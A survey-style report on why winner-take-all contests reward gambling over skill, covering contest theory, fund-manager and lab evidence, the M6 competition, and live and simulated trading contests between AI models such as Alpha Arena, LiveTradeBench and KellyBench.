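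This last motive for gambling probably matters less in tests of AI agents, where an agent usually can't gain by making a rival quit. But an agent that is behind has a reason to gamble whenever it can see the leaderboard and faces a deadline.

### Why a follower avoids the leader's bets

A follower also needs to bet differently from the leader. In the roulette example, the leader can protect its lead by staking 60 on red as well. If red comes up, the leader has 170 and the follower 120. If it doesn't, the leader has 50 and the follower nothing. The leader finishes first either way, so the follower would have a better chance betting on black. If each of them picks red or black at random, without seeing the other's choice, the follower's chance of winning falls from 49% to 24%.

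Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, analyses this problem as a research race between two companies. In each period, each company chooses one of two lines of research, either of which may move it one step forward. If they choose the same line, they succeed or fail together, so the gap between them stays the same. A company that is well ahead therefore wants to copy its rival, while the rival wants to choose a different line.

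If both lines are equally promising, each company picks one at random. If one line is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the follower less than half the time. The follower gives up some expected progress to avoid choosing the same line as the leader, so the leader's advantage tends to grow. But if one line is much better, both companies take it.

Cabral warns that the two-player assumption is important, and compares the problem with sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader can cover the other boat by matching its course. With more boats, the best strategy is much more complicated.

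For larger fields, *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives a rule based on the share of contestants who win. If fewer than half win, a contestant should make its results more variable and less correlated with everyone else's. If more than half win, it should do the opposite. Suppose a contestant's results follow a bell curve, and it needs a result at least one standard deviation above its average to win. It then wins 16% of the time. If it doubles its standard deviation without changing its average, the result it needs is only half a standard deviation above average, and it wins 31% of the time. But if it needs only a result one standard deviation below average, doubling the standard deviation cuts its chance of winning from 84% to 69%.

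In a trading contest, agents that read the same news may buy the same assets. An agent that wants to finish first then has a reason to hold different assets, even if it expects them to return less.

### When players differ in skill

The Seel–Strack results so far assume equal players, but Seel and Strack also solve the contest for two players with different starting balances. Suppose one starts with 100 and the other with 50, and all bets are fair. The poorer player first gambles for 100 or nothing and, if that succeeds, plays exactly as the richer player does. It loses everything on this first gamble half the time, and wins the contest one time in four. *Gambling in contests with random initial law* (Feng and Hobson, 2016) extends the model to random starting balances.

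Differences in skill matter more for a test of AI agents. The bold agent from the earlier table has a mean balance of 140 and ends with 160 five times in six, so it wins 83% of the time against five idle agents. If the five rivals instead gamble according to the equilibrium formula, with no edge, the bold agent's chance of winning falls to 23%, which is its mean balance divided by 600. The steady agent would win 18% of the time, hardly more than the 17% chance of an agent with no skill.

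If the five gamblers kept the same strategy, the bold agent would need about 160 such contests for a 95% chance of winning more of them than one particular rival. Its skill would eventually show in the ranking, but few tests include nearly that many contests.

*Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) finds the same effect when all the players adjust to one another. Each contestant is either strong or weak, which determines their average performance, and can add any fair gamble to it. Contestants take more risk when there are more rivals or fewer winners, so winning depends less on ability. When players can't choose their risk, adding contestants always raises the expected ability of the winner, but when they can, it stops doing so once the field reaches a certain size. Inviting more models to a winner-take-all contest may therefore not help find the best one.

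### When fair bets are hard to find

The equilibrium for six players requires bets that can turn 100 into as much as 600. Betting and trading environments offer such bets, though usually with fees or a bookmaker's margin. A simulated shop offers fewer, because customer demand limits how much an agent can gain by ordering far too much stock on a guess. Results in a business test would therefore probably spread less widely than the model predicts. But an agent needs only a small gamble, such as the bet for 111, to overtake a close rival, and a single oversized order may be enough.

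The random steps in Seel and Strack's model are fixed amounts of money, whereas investments tend to move by percentages. Whitmeyer (2021), in *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests*, also solves the percentage version. If the balance has no tendency to grow, the spread of final balances is exactly the same in both versions.

Players don't become cautious when they have access to good bets. In Whitmeyer's percentage version with six players, the highest balance at which anyone stops is 6 times the starting money when bets have no expected gain, and 36 times when the average growth rate is a quarter of the variance. In Seel and Strack's version with n players, if the upward drift is too strong, there is no equilibrium in which players stop in finite time, because each player can reach any target with a probability above 1/n.

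All these models also assume the players are trying to finish first. An AI agent alone in a simulation may not know that anyone will rank it. But the developer who writes its instructions may know, and can tell it to play boldly.

### When first place isn't all that counts

Players who value the money they end with as well as the prize have just as much reason to gamble if the available bets are fair and they don't mind risk. A fair bet can improve a player's chance of the prize without changing its expected balance. Caring about money discourages gambling only if the bets lose money on average or the player dislikes large losses.

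Some organisers care only about the best result. Nutz and Zhang give the example of an architecture competition, where the client builds only the winning design. They prove that a single prize maximises the winner's expected result, whether the drift is positive, zero or negative. Dividing the reward more evenly among the ranks makes players stop sooner. By contrast, an evaluator of AI agents usually wants to know how an agent will do next time, and a lucky balance of 327 doesn't help predict that.

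Charging players a fee to report their results makes them gamble more. In Whitmeyer's model, players see their final balance and then decide whether to pay the fee to enter it in the contest. A low balance isn't worth the fee, so players risk ending with nothing for a chance at a higher one. With six players and a fee worth 5% of the prize, his formula implies that each player has a 55% chance of ending with nothing, even though the bets are still fair.

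It is less clear whether a single prize also discourages effort. According to Embrey and colleagues, Hvide showed in 2002 that contestants who can increase their variance for free will put in no effort and choose unlimited variance. By contrast, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, find that a winner-take-all prize maximises expected effort for a wide range of effort costs, even when contestants choose their own risk. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, finds that for a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes make performance both higher on average and riskier.

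In a contest between AI models, developers make much of the effort. A prize for first place might therefore lead them to build better trading agents, even if the ranking is a poor guide to which agent is best.

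## Do fund managers and human traders gamble when they are ranked?

Contest theory predicts that a player who is behind will gamble to catch up. Researchers testing this on people must separate the effect of the ranking from an ordinary taste for gambling, because some people gamble even without a rival, as the students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment did when they kept playing a losing game. Economists have compared fund managers who are ahead of their rivals with managers who are behind, and they have run experiments in which only some investors see a ranking.

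### Funds that are behind at mid-year

A mutual fund invests the pooled savings of many people. The company that runs it usually charges a percentage of the money it manages, so it earns more when new savers invest. According to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), new money tends to go to the fund with the best relative performance in the calendar year.

A top result attracts much more money to a fund than a bad result drives away. Suppose a fund that finishes near the average attracts $5 million, a fund near the top attracts $50 million, and a fund near the bottom loses $5 million. A manager heading for an average finish can raise the expected inflow from $5 million to $22.5 million by taking a gamble that is equally likely to move the fund to the top or the bottom, even if the gamble adds nothing to the savers' expected return.

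Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for gambling in the records of 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They compared the volatility of each fund's returns, or how much they fluctuated, late in the year with their volatility earlier that year. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility more than funds that were ahead. Comparing losers with winners in the same year matters because a more volatile market can raise every fund's volatility without any decision by its manager.

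In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, Chevalier and Ellison (1997) estimated how new money responded to past returns for funds between 1982 and 1992. From the shape of that response, they worked out when a fund company would gain from taking more risk or less. In the 1995 draft, they compared each fund's shareholdings in September and December, and found that funds changed their risk in the direction that would bring in more money.

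### Why daily returns changed the answer

Brown and colleagues used monthly returns, so splitting a year at the end of June left only six returns in each half, too few to measure one fund's volatility well. If monthly returns follow a bell curve and a fund's true risk never changes, its measured standard deviation still has about a 32% chance of being at least a quarter higher in the second half than in the first. With 126 daily returns in each half, that chance is below 1%.

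Random errors of this kind should partly cancel out across hundreds of funds and many years, but a bias would not. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) found that the losers seemed to raise their risk more than the winners when it was measured with monthly returns, but not with daily returns for the same funds. Busse traced the monthly result to autocorrelation, meaning that one day's return is related to the returns of the days before.

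Autocorrelation matters because a monthly return is the sum of about 21 daily returns. If the daily returns are uncorrelated, the monthly variance is 21 times the daily variance. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous day's, the monthly variance is 21 + 2 × 20 × 0.2 = 29 times the daily variance. The monthly standard deviation is then about 18% higher, although the daily swings are no larger. A fund whose autocorrelation rose during the year would look in monthly data as if it had taken more risk.

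Busse used American data from 1985 to 1995. The monthly method gave the same answer in those years as Brown and colleagues had found earlier, which suggests that the disagreement comes mainly from the method rather than the period. The criticism probably weakens Chevalier and Ellison's result less, because a change in a fund's holdings is more direct evidence of a decision than a change in how its returns fluctuate.

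Later studies also disagree. Some researchers found that in the 1990s and early 2000s, leading funds raised their risk more than trailing funds did. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found that before 2000, poor performers took more risk towards the end of the year, but that they stopped doing so afterwards. It also found less of this behaviour when new money became less concentrated in the top funds. That fits the theory, since managers have less reason to gamble when a top finish brings in less extra money. Still, the evidence from funds is too mixed to support a general rule that losing managers gamble.

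### When a bad year can cost the job

The contest model leaves out dismissal, but a fund manager who finishes last may be out of work.

In the example above, suppose the manager receives 1% of any new money and loses 1% of any money that leaves. An average finish then earns the manager $50,000, while the gamble earns $225,000 on average. If finishing near the bottom also gets the manager fired, the gamble is worth taking only if being fired costs the manager less than $350,000. A manager with a long career ahead could easily lose more than that.

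Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that younger managers were more likely to lose their jobs if their fund's risk differed from the average for funds with the same objective. This was true of both beta, which measures how strongly a fund moves with the market, and unsystematic risk, the part of its movement that the market doesn't explain. Younger managers accordingly took less unsystematic risk than older ones and strayed less from what similar funds did.

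Fear of dismissal thus discourages managers from making the large, unusual bets that, in contest theory, a player who is behind should make. It may also help explain why the fund studies disagree. Managers hope to attract new money and fear losing their jobs, and the balance between the two can change from year to year and from manager to manager. The same mid-year loss could therefore lead one manager to gamble and another to play safe.

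### Experiments that change only the ranking

In *Rank matters*, Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014) offered 180 students in Gothenburg the same bets but showed a ranking to only some of them. The students played in groups of ten. Each started with 15,000 tokens and, in each of twelve rounds, had to divide 100 shares among several lotteries, all with an expected profit of zero.

A long-shot lottery lost 15 tokens per share five times in six and gained 75 one time in six. A small-win lottery gained 15 five times in six and lost 75 one time in six. These two lotteries have the same standard deviation and closely resemble the lottery agent and the insurer from the start of this report. An even lottery gained or lost 20 with equal probability.

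A student's position might affect which lottery they choose. Suppose one round remains and a student is 5,000 tokens behind a rival whose balance won't change. By putting all 100 shares into one lottery, the student could gain 7,500 tokens from the long shot, 2,000 from the even lottery or 1,500 from the small-win lottery, so only the long shot offers a chance of catching up. But a student with a modest lead has a five-in-six chance of keeping it with the small-win lottery.

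One third of the students saw only their own results and earned money in proportion to their final tokens. Another third earned money the same way but also saw everyone's holdings after each round. The rest earned money based on their rank, from 500 Swedish kronor for first place down to 100 for fifth, and the bottom five got nothing.

Among students paid by rank, the one in last place put about 23 percentage points more into long shots than the one in first place. Among students who saw the ranking but were not competing for a prize, this gap was about 18 points, and it grew by another 14 points in the last three rounds. Students who saw no ranking showed no clear gap. The researchers concluded that a desire for status mattered more than the prize. But the estimate of the prize's own effect is imprecise, because the gap could plausibly differ between the two ranked groups by anything from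 25 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

The ranking changed which students held long shots, but it did not make the students as a whole favor them more. The average share in long shots was 19% without a ranking and 21% in both groups with one, and students in every group put the most money into the small-win lottery. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed the effect.

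The students also did not follow the advice that someone who is behind should avoid the leader's bets. For each type of lottery, they could choose a version in which one die roll decided everyone's result or a version with a separate roll for each student. A student who is behind should prefer the separate roll, but students put about half their shares into the shared version regardless of their rank.

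Dijk and colleagues also measured how much each student disliked losses, by asking which coin tosses with a possible loss they would accept. Among those paid by rank, the students who disliked losses most put about 21 points less into long shots than those who disliked them least, a gap nearly as large as the one between last place and first. But dislike of losses made no difference to the share in long shots in the group with a ranking and no prize, so the finding is not very secure.

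### Professionals take more risk when they fall behind

Students may not behave like people who invest for a living. For a 2016 draft of *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel took a mobile laboratory to 204 finance professionals, including traders, fund managers and private bankers. The professionals played a game in groups of six for eight rounds. Each started with 90 euros and had a one-in-five chance of being paid their earnings.

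In each round, the professionals divided their money between a safe asset, which paid 1.5%, and a risky one, which paid 3.6% on average with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could also borrow at the safe rate to invest up to 200% of their money in the risky asset.

| What the professionals saw and what decided their pay | Number of people | Average share in the risky asset | Change for each place lower in the ranking |
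|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, pay by final wealth | 48 | 87.8% | No clear change |
| Anonymous ranking, pay by final wealth | 84 | 104.1% | +5.7 points |
| Anonymous ranking, pay by rank | 72 | 110.8% | +7.8 points |

An anonymous ranking with no prize raised the average share of money that professionals put into the risky investment by 16 percentage points. Those in first place invested about 95% of their money in it whether or not they could see the ranking. Those in the bottom three places invested 116% to 120% if they could see the ranking, about 30 points more than professionals in the same position who couldn't. The average was a further 7 points higher when there was also a prize, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

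A person in last place has usually lost money, and losses can change behaviour even without a ranking. In all three groups, the professionals took more risk after poor returns. The estimates in the last column allow for this by comparing people with similar returns so far.

This extra risk is also not strictly a gamble, because the risky asset has the higher average return. The Kelly stake here is roughly the extra return divided by the variance, which is 0.021/0.159², or about 83% of one's money. The professionals without a ranking invested close to that. Those at the bottom of a visible ranking invested 118%, which lowers long-run growth by only about 0.15 percentage points a round compared with the Kelly stake. The experiment is good evidence that rankings change how much risk professionals take, but weaker evidence that rankings lead them to bet recklessly.

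The published version, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), covers 657 professionals and 432 students. Both an unpaid ranking and a rank-based prize made professionals who were behind take more risk, while students responded only to the prize. In Dijk and colleagues' Gothenburg experiment, however, an unpaid ranking did affect students. The lotteries there all had the same expected return, so students could chase a better rank without giving up expected money. In the 2018 experiment, a change in risk also changed the expected return. This might explain why the students' results differed, but neither experiment tested it.

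Other experiments suggest that how people learn their rank matters. *Social motives and risk-taking in investment decisions*, with 864 students and 330 professionals, found that publicly naming the winners or losers affected how much risk students took but had little effect on professionals. In *Winners and losers in investment competition* (2024), participants made their portfolios riskier after falling in rank and safer after rising, whatever their overall position.

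### The M6 contest

The M6 competition ran for a year from March 2022. Teams chose investments from 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a share. They could change their choices every four weeks, twelve times in all. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that 163 teams took part from the beginning and that the organisers offered $300,000 in prizes for forecasting, investment and the two combined.

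The investment score was the portfolio's return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. Doubling every position doubles both, so a team couldn't improve its score just by betting more. But the prizes depended on rank, going to the top five teams over the year and the top three in each quarter.

Teams could take long positions, which gain when a price rises, or short positions, which gain when it falls. About three quarters of the money teams committed was in long positions, so a team that went mostly short would tend to move up the ranking when the others fell, and down when they rose. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, worked out how a team could use this to finish first.

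The strategy starts with mostly short positions, so that the team's results differ from those of the crowd. A team that takes the lead switches to mostly long positions, so that it gains when its rivals do. A team goes short again if it is far behind, or if it is not in the lead when the contest is nearly over. Leading and trailing teams behave much like the leader and the follower in Cabral's research race.

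Staněk simulated the contest many times with 163 teams. In each simulation, 162 teams chose their portfolios at random, with slightly more long positions than short ones, and the remaining team followed one of the strategies in this table.

| Strategy of the last team | Average score | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-20 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, like the others | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
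| Equal long positions in everything | 6.37 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Some real ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Maximise the chance of first place | −6.78 | 1.9% | 12.6% |

The team that aimed for first place had the worst average score of the four teams but the best chance of winning. It also finished at the very bottom unusually often. A portfolio of equal long positions had more than twice the average score of a random portfolio but won far less often, because its results were rarely extreme. Finishing in the top 20 was a much better sign of skill than winning, since the skilled team did so more than twice as often as the team that aimed for first.

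In another test, Staněk replaced the invented prices and portfolios with random samples of the real ones from M6. The strategy then won 5.9% of the time. But asset returns were low that year, and going short gave a slightly better average score than copying a typical entrant, so part of that success was due to market conditions that year.

The real results look much like the simulated ones. Teams whose share of long positions was below the median took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year. These teams were also unusually common at the bottom of the rankings. The pattern also held in the last quarter, when equal long positions did well, so falling prices don't explain it.

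This doesn't prove that the teams were gambling for rank. A team that held nearly everything long could hardly finish far from the middle, so teams that had gone short, whatever their reasons, were bound to fill the top and bottom ranks. Most entrants also weren't reckless in the ordinary sense. Makridakis and colleagues report that 75% of the teams that chose their own investments had less volatile portfolios than one with equal long positions in everything. But at least one entrant did play for rank. Miguel Perez Michaus, who came second in the combined contest, described using "risk expansion/contraction to maximize my chances" of winning its prize.

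The results also don't show that the winners had more skill than the losers. Staněk found that if every team had the same expected score, differences at least as large as the real ones would appear about 93% of the time. The top scores were no higher than the same number of random portfolios would be likely to produce. But one year is too short to rule out skill. Even the simulated team with real skill, whose expected score was nearly double that of equal long positions, reached the top ten only 15% of the time.

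Spreading the prizes more evenly may discourage playing for rank, and in Nutz and Zhang's model it makes players stop sooner. Staněk doubts that it would have helped much in M6, because people also want to win for its own sake. The experiments give this view some support, since students in Gothenburg and professionals in the mobile laboratory both took different risks when the only reward was a higher place in an anonymous table.

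## What did live trading contests between AI models reward?

The M6 contest lasted a year, and its score took risk into account. Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1's contest between AI models, judged its entrants on profit, let them use leverage and ended its first season after 17 days. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money in October 2025 and let the public watch them trade.

### Season 1

Under the rules described in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow the price of a coin, never expire, and let a trader bet on a rise or a fall. They also make leverage easy. At 20 times leverage, a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the money behind a position.

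Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, trading indicators and the state of its account, but no news. It could then open a position, hold or close. All six models had the same instructions, and their only goal was to maximise profit. Nof1 also showed each model its Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns), hoping this would reduce risky trading.

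Four of the six models lost money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* report the same top two balances but different balances for the others.

| Model | Final balance, from Protos | Final balance, from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
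| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

ForkLog took its figures from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and noted that the contest's website showed worse results. The Protos figures are probably final, because they match the percentages in a later Chinese overview, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). The two sets of figures have the same winner but differ on who came fourth. In both, the six models together lost more than a quarter of their money.

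The winner depended on the closing date. By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. On Friday 31 October, DeepSeek led Qwen by $14,764 to $13,121, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. By the close on Monday, DeepSeek had lost 29% of its Friday balance and Qwen had lost 7%. DeepSeek would have won if the contest had ended before the weekend.

### Why the positions were so large

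In early trials, the models traded so often that fees consumed their small gains. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage and rewriting the instructions to encourage fewer, larger positions. It also tied the size of each position to the model's confidence in the trade, which the model reported as a number from 0 to 1.

Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found that confidence appeared unrelated to trading results. A bettor who overestimates an edge stakes too much even when using the Kelly formula, and models following these instructions could make the same mistake. Larger positions could make an overconfident model more likely to finish first, as well as more likely to finish last.

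Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. It paid $1,654 in fees on 43 trades, or about $38 a trade, while Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades, or less than $6 a trade. Since the exchange charges a percentage of the amount traded, Qwen's average trade was probably about seven times as large as Gemini's. But position size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because GPT-5 took much smaller positions than Qwen and still lost the most.

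One trade that Nof1 describes shows how much a single position could matter. On 19 October, Claude had $10,259 and bought about $67,000 of bitcoin at $108,026 a coin. It planned to sell at $111,000 for a gain of about $1,840, or at $106,361 for a loss of about $1,030. If bitcoin's price had no tendency to rise or fall, it had about a 36% chance of reaching $111,000 first, and the expected profit before fees was zero.

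The price reached $111,000 less than 16 hours later. Just before the sale, Claude's account was up 23% since the start of the contest, compared with less than 3% when it bought the bitcoin. The Sharpe ratio Claude was shown had risen from 0.018 to 0.026, so the feedback that Nof1 had added to reduce risk-taking gave Claude no reason to take less risk. Claude finished the contest down 31%.

### A random trader for comparison

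Near the contest's peak, two models had doubled their balances. To test whether luck could explain these gains, Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated a trader that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and trading frequency. The random trader made at least as much as the best model in about 10% of simulations.

Alpha Arena had six entrants, and if six independent random traders each have a 10% chance of doing that well, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The real entrants weren't fully independent, since they traded the same coins at the same time, but a doubled balance at the top of the table was still weak evidence of skill. The models then lost most of those gains, and Ross concluded that none had done better than random trading.

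The simulation doesn't rule out that the models had some skill. Such large swings would hide a small edge, or a small tendency to make bad trades. Nof1 warned that early success might be luck, and the ranking changed from one of its trial runs to the next.

Much of the outside interest was in extreme results. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, offered bets on the biggest winner, the biggest loser and whether any model would reach $50,000. A steady 10% gain would not have mattered for most of those bets.

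### Season 1.5 and its four sets of instructions

Nof1 ran a second contest for two weeks, ending on 3 December 2025, in which eight models traded contracts that tracked American technology shares. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes four modes. Each model received $10,000 for each mode, so Nof1 put up $320,000 in all.

| Mode | What changed | Return of Grok 4.20, the winner |
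|---|---|---|
| New Baseline | Models got market news and a memory | 0.48% |
| Monk Mode | Instructions stressed protecting capital | 3.66% |
| Situational Awareness | Models saw their rivals' results and their own rank | 34.59% |
| Max Leverage | Models had to use high leverage in every trade | 1.93% |

The four returns in the table, which come from Sina and the news site AIgazine, average 10.2%. Sina and AIgazine report a gain of 12.11% for Grok, but Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* reports a balance of about $11,060, a gain of 10.6%. AIgazine elsewhere gives Grok a final balance of $14,673 in the mode that showed rankings, which would be a gain of 47%. The models kept trading after the official end, so these figures probably come from different days.

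About 85% of Grok's total profit in the table came from one of its four runs. Without that run, its average return would have been about 2%, which would still have stood out because most of its rivals lost heavily. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 runs made a profit and that the entrants together lost about a third of their money. If all four of Grok's runs were profitable, only two of the other seven models' 28 runs were.

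Four profits out of four is the best sign of skill in either season, but all four runs covered the same two weeks. A habit that suited those weeks, such as favouring certain shares, could have helped in every mode. Three of the profits were also under 4%.

Success in Season 1 didn't carry over. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1, the only two models to make money in October, each had less than $6,000 of their $10,000 left soon after the end of Season 1.5. Their trading habits also changed. Qwen, for example, made 43 trades in all of Season 1 but 1,418 in the rank-aware mode of Season 1.5 alone. The assets, instructions and available information had all changed between the seasons, so it isn't clear which change made the difference.

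With only one run per model in each mode, an evaluator can't tell whether seeing their rank made the models gamble when they fell behind, as the finance professionals did in Kirchler and colleagues' experiment. Any difference between the modes could be ordinary variation between runs. Grok made only 158 trades when it could see its rivals. Being ahead may have made it cautious, or its few trades may have gone well and put it ahead.

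The modes are more useful for studying behaviour than profit, because a run produces one final balance but often hundreds of decisions. An evaluator could compare how much leverage all eight models used with and without a ranking, and check whether each model used more after falling in the ranking. The maximum-leverage mode would show less about what models choose if it forced them to use high leverage, as ForkLog reports. Sina reports instead that the mode lifted the limit on leverage, which would have left the choice to the model.

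### Did taking more risk pay in other contests?

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) ran a longer test with newer models. From April 2026, ten models each managed $100,000 for six weeks, trading currencies, precious metals and a share index at live prices. All had the same leverage settings, but each chose how much leverage to use. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports returns from +9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2.

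DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns (falls from the highest balance reached so far). GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and roughly broke even. In its release, HKU Business School says that Kimi K2.5 managed risk more carefully and earned the most, but it also lists Qwen first and Kimi second. It is safer to conclude only that a careful model finished near the top.

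Higher leverage almost automatically brings larger drawdowns, so the drawdowns are little evidence of skill. The returns are more informative because they show that higher leverage didn't lead to first place this time. But leveraged bets that did badly over these six weeks might not do badly over the next six. In Alpha Arena's first season, the model with the largest positions won.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) allowed no leverage or short selling. In it, 21 models managed two portfolios over 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. One portfolio held shares in 15 large American companies, the other held bets on Polymarket, and both could also hold cash.

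All 21 models made money on shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. A typical share portfolio's 50-day return in the test had a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst models. The portfolios held many of the same shares, so chance affected the differences between them less than that figure suggests. Even so, a share ranking based on those 50 days is weak evidence of which model is better.

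On Polymarket, only four models made money, and the average return was −22%. Models could still take large risks without leverage, because a contract becomes worthless if the event it describes doesn't happen. The five models with the least volatile portfolios gained about 1% on average, while the five with the most volatile lost 34%. Part of that gap is to be expected, because a large percentage loss outweighs a gain of the same percentage.

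Yu and colleagues tested the models in two markets, and a model's Sharpe ratio in shares had almost no relation to its Sharpe ratio on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares, 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket. Either the two markets require different skills or luck determined much of both rankings, and one trading period isn't enough to tell which.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models were trading at random. They recalculated each model's returns as if it had held the portfolio it chose several days earlier. If the choices were random, old ones should do as well as new ones. On Polymarket, longer delays lowered returns by about 2%, while in shares a two-day delay made almost no difference. This suggests that the models responded to current information, at least on Polymarket, though most of them still lost money.

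### Would a simple portfolio have done better?

A contest ranks models against one another, so its winner may still do worse than a trading rule that uses no AI. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared trading agents with such rules in nine simulated futures. Each future begins with real market data up to July 2026, then follows an invented crisis and its aftermath until the end of 2035. Two trading systems, each tested with two language models, went through all nine futures once, for a total of 36 runs.

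The main comparison was a portfolio that split its money equally among 15 assets and restored the equal split every ten trading days. It beat the agents in 31 of the 36 runs. A rule that put more money into less volatile assets did equally well. A portfolio that started with an equal split and never traded again beat the agents in only three runs.

The simulation may favour rebalancing. It moves each asset's price towards a preset level at the end of each stage of the crisis, so a price that strays tends to come back. Regular rebalancing means selling assets that have risen and buying assets that have fallen, which is profitable when prices behave this way. Luo and colleagues warn that rebalancing may be less profitable in real markets.

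The results also show how one large gain can raise a mean-profit score. The best agent's average return was 77.8%, against 70.2% for the rebalanced portfolio, but it beat the portfolio in only four of the nine futures. Its lead came almost entirely from a simulated currency crisis, in which it gained 138.7% and the portfolio 73.9%. Without that future, both averages are about 70%.

Luo and colleagues also ranked the agents by replaying their learned strategies on real prices from 2020 to 2026. The agent that ranked first in the replay ranked first in only one of the nine futures, and its median rank was last of four. The agents had learned from the same prices, so success in the replay could reflect a close fit to past prices. With only four agents, though, the order can change a lot by chance.

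A good final balance can hide the fact that an agent is broken. In a simulated energy crisis, one agent finished with a gain of 86.3% even though it had discarded all the trading signals it found and its holdings had drifted towards an equal split.

### What one market period can show

When models trade over the same dates, a general rise or fall in prices affects them all, so no model gains an advantage just by starting in a good month. LiveTradeBench's 21 profits on shares look ordinary when compared with one another, though they would look like skill if compared with results from a falling market.

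Testing models over the same dates removes only the luck that affects them all equally. Suppose one model always bets on rising prices and another always bets on falling prices, and neither can predict anything. Which one wins depends on whether prices rise or fall that fortnight. Repeating the contest a hundred times with the same prices would produce the same winner each time, and the evaluator might mistake that consistency for skill.

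A model's result therefore includes two kinds of luck, one from how well the period suits the model's habits and the other from differences between its own runs. Suppose the two are independent and each has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Test | Standard deviation of the model's average return |
|---|---|
| One run in one period | 28 points |
| Five runs in the same period | 22 points |
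| A hundred runs in the same period | 20 points |
| One run in each of five separate periods | 13 points |

Testing over five separate periods reduces the error far more than a hundred runs in a single period, because repeated runs can't average out the luck of that period. The same limit applies to KellyBench, which uses a single football season.

A single period can still reveal costly habits, regardless of which model won. By Protos' figures, Gemini's fees in Season 1 were more than 13% of its starting money, and it would have owed them whichever way prices moved. An evaluator can also see whether a model follows its own plan for closing a position, or how much it would lose if prices fell by 10%.

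The best result in a contest is a poor guide to how models do in general. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle followed 11 AI contests in financial markets and found that at least one model made a profit in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. Public contests may also miss the best trading agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, found no lasting edge in any AI trading bot he tracks, but he expects that people who build a successful one will keep quiet about it.

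Nof1 plans longer contests and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding, though Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina. Buying and holding would be a useful comparison for a model that mostly bets on rising prices, but only if both use the same leverage. Otherwise, a model that holds five times as much of the same asset would appear to beat the market whenever prices rise steadily.

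## What do repeated betting and business simulations show about luck and ruin?

An evaluator can rerun a simulation, unlike a live market, and count how often the same agent makes money or goes broke. The AI company General Reasoning released KellyBench, a football betting simulation, in April 2026. Grady and colleagues used it to run each of five models through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times.

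### One season, 25 runs

On each of the season's 120 matchdays, the agent sees the day's matches and the bookmakers' odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, and on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It also has match results going back to 1993, player statistics and a computer for building forecasting models. Once the bets are settled, it receives the new results.

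The bookmakers' margin is about 5.3%, so a bettor with no edge loses about 5% of each stake on average. Such a bettor who stakes 5% of the current balance each time would lose about 25% of the money over 115 bets, the average number GPT-5.4 placed in a season, and about 60% over 360 bets, the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Average number of bets |
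|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 178 |

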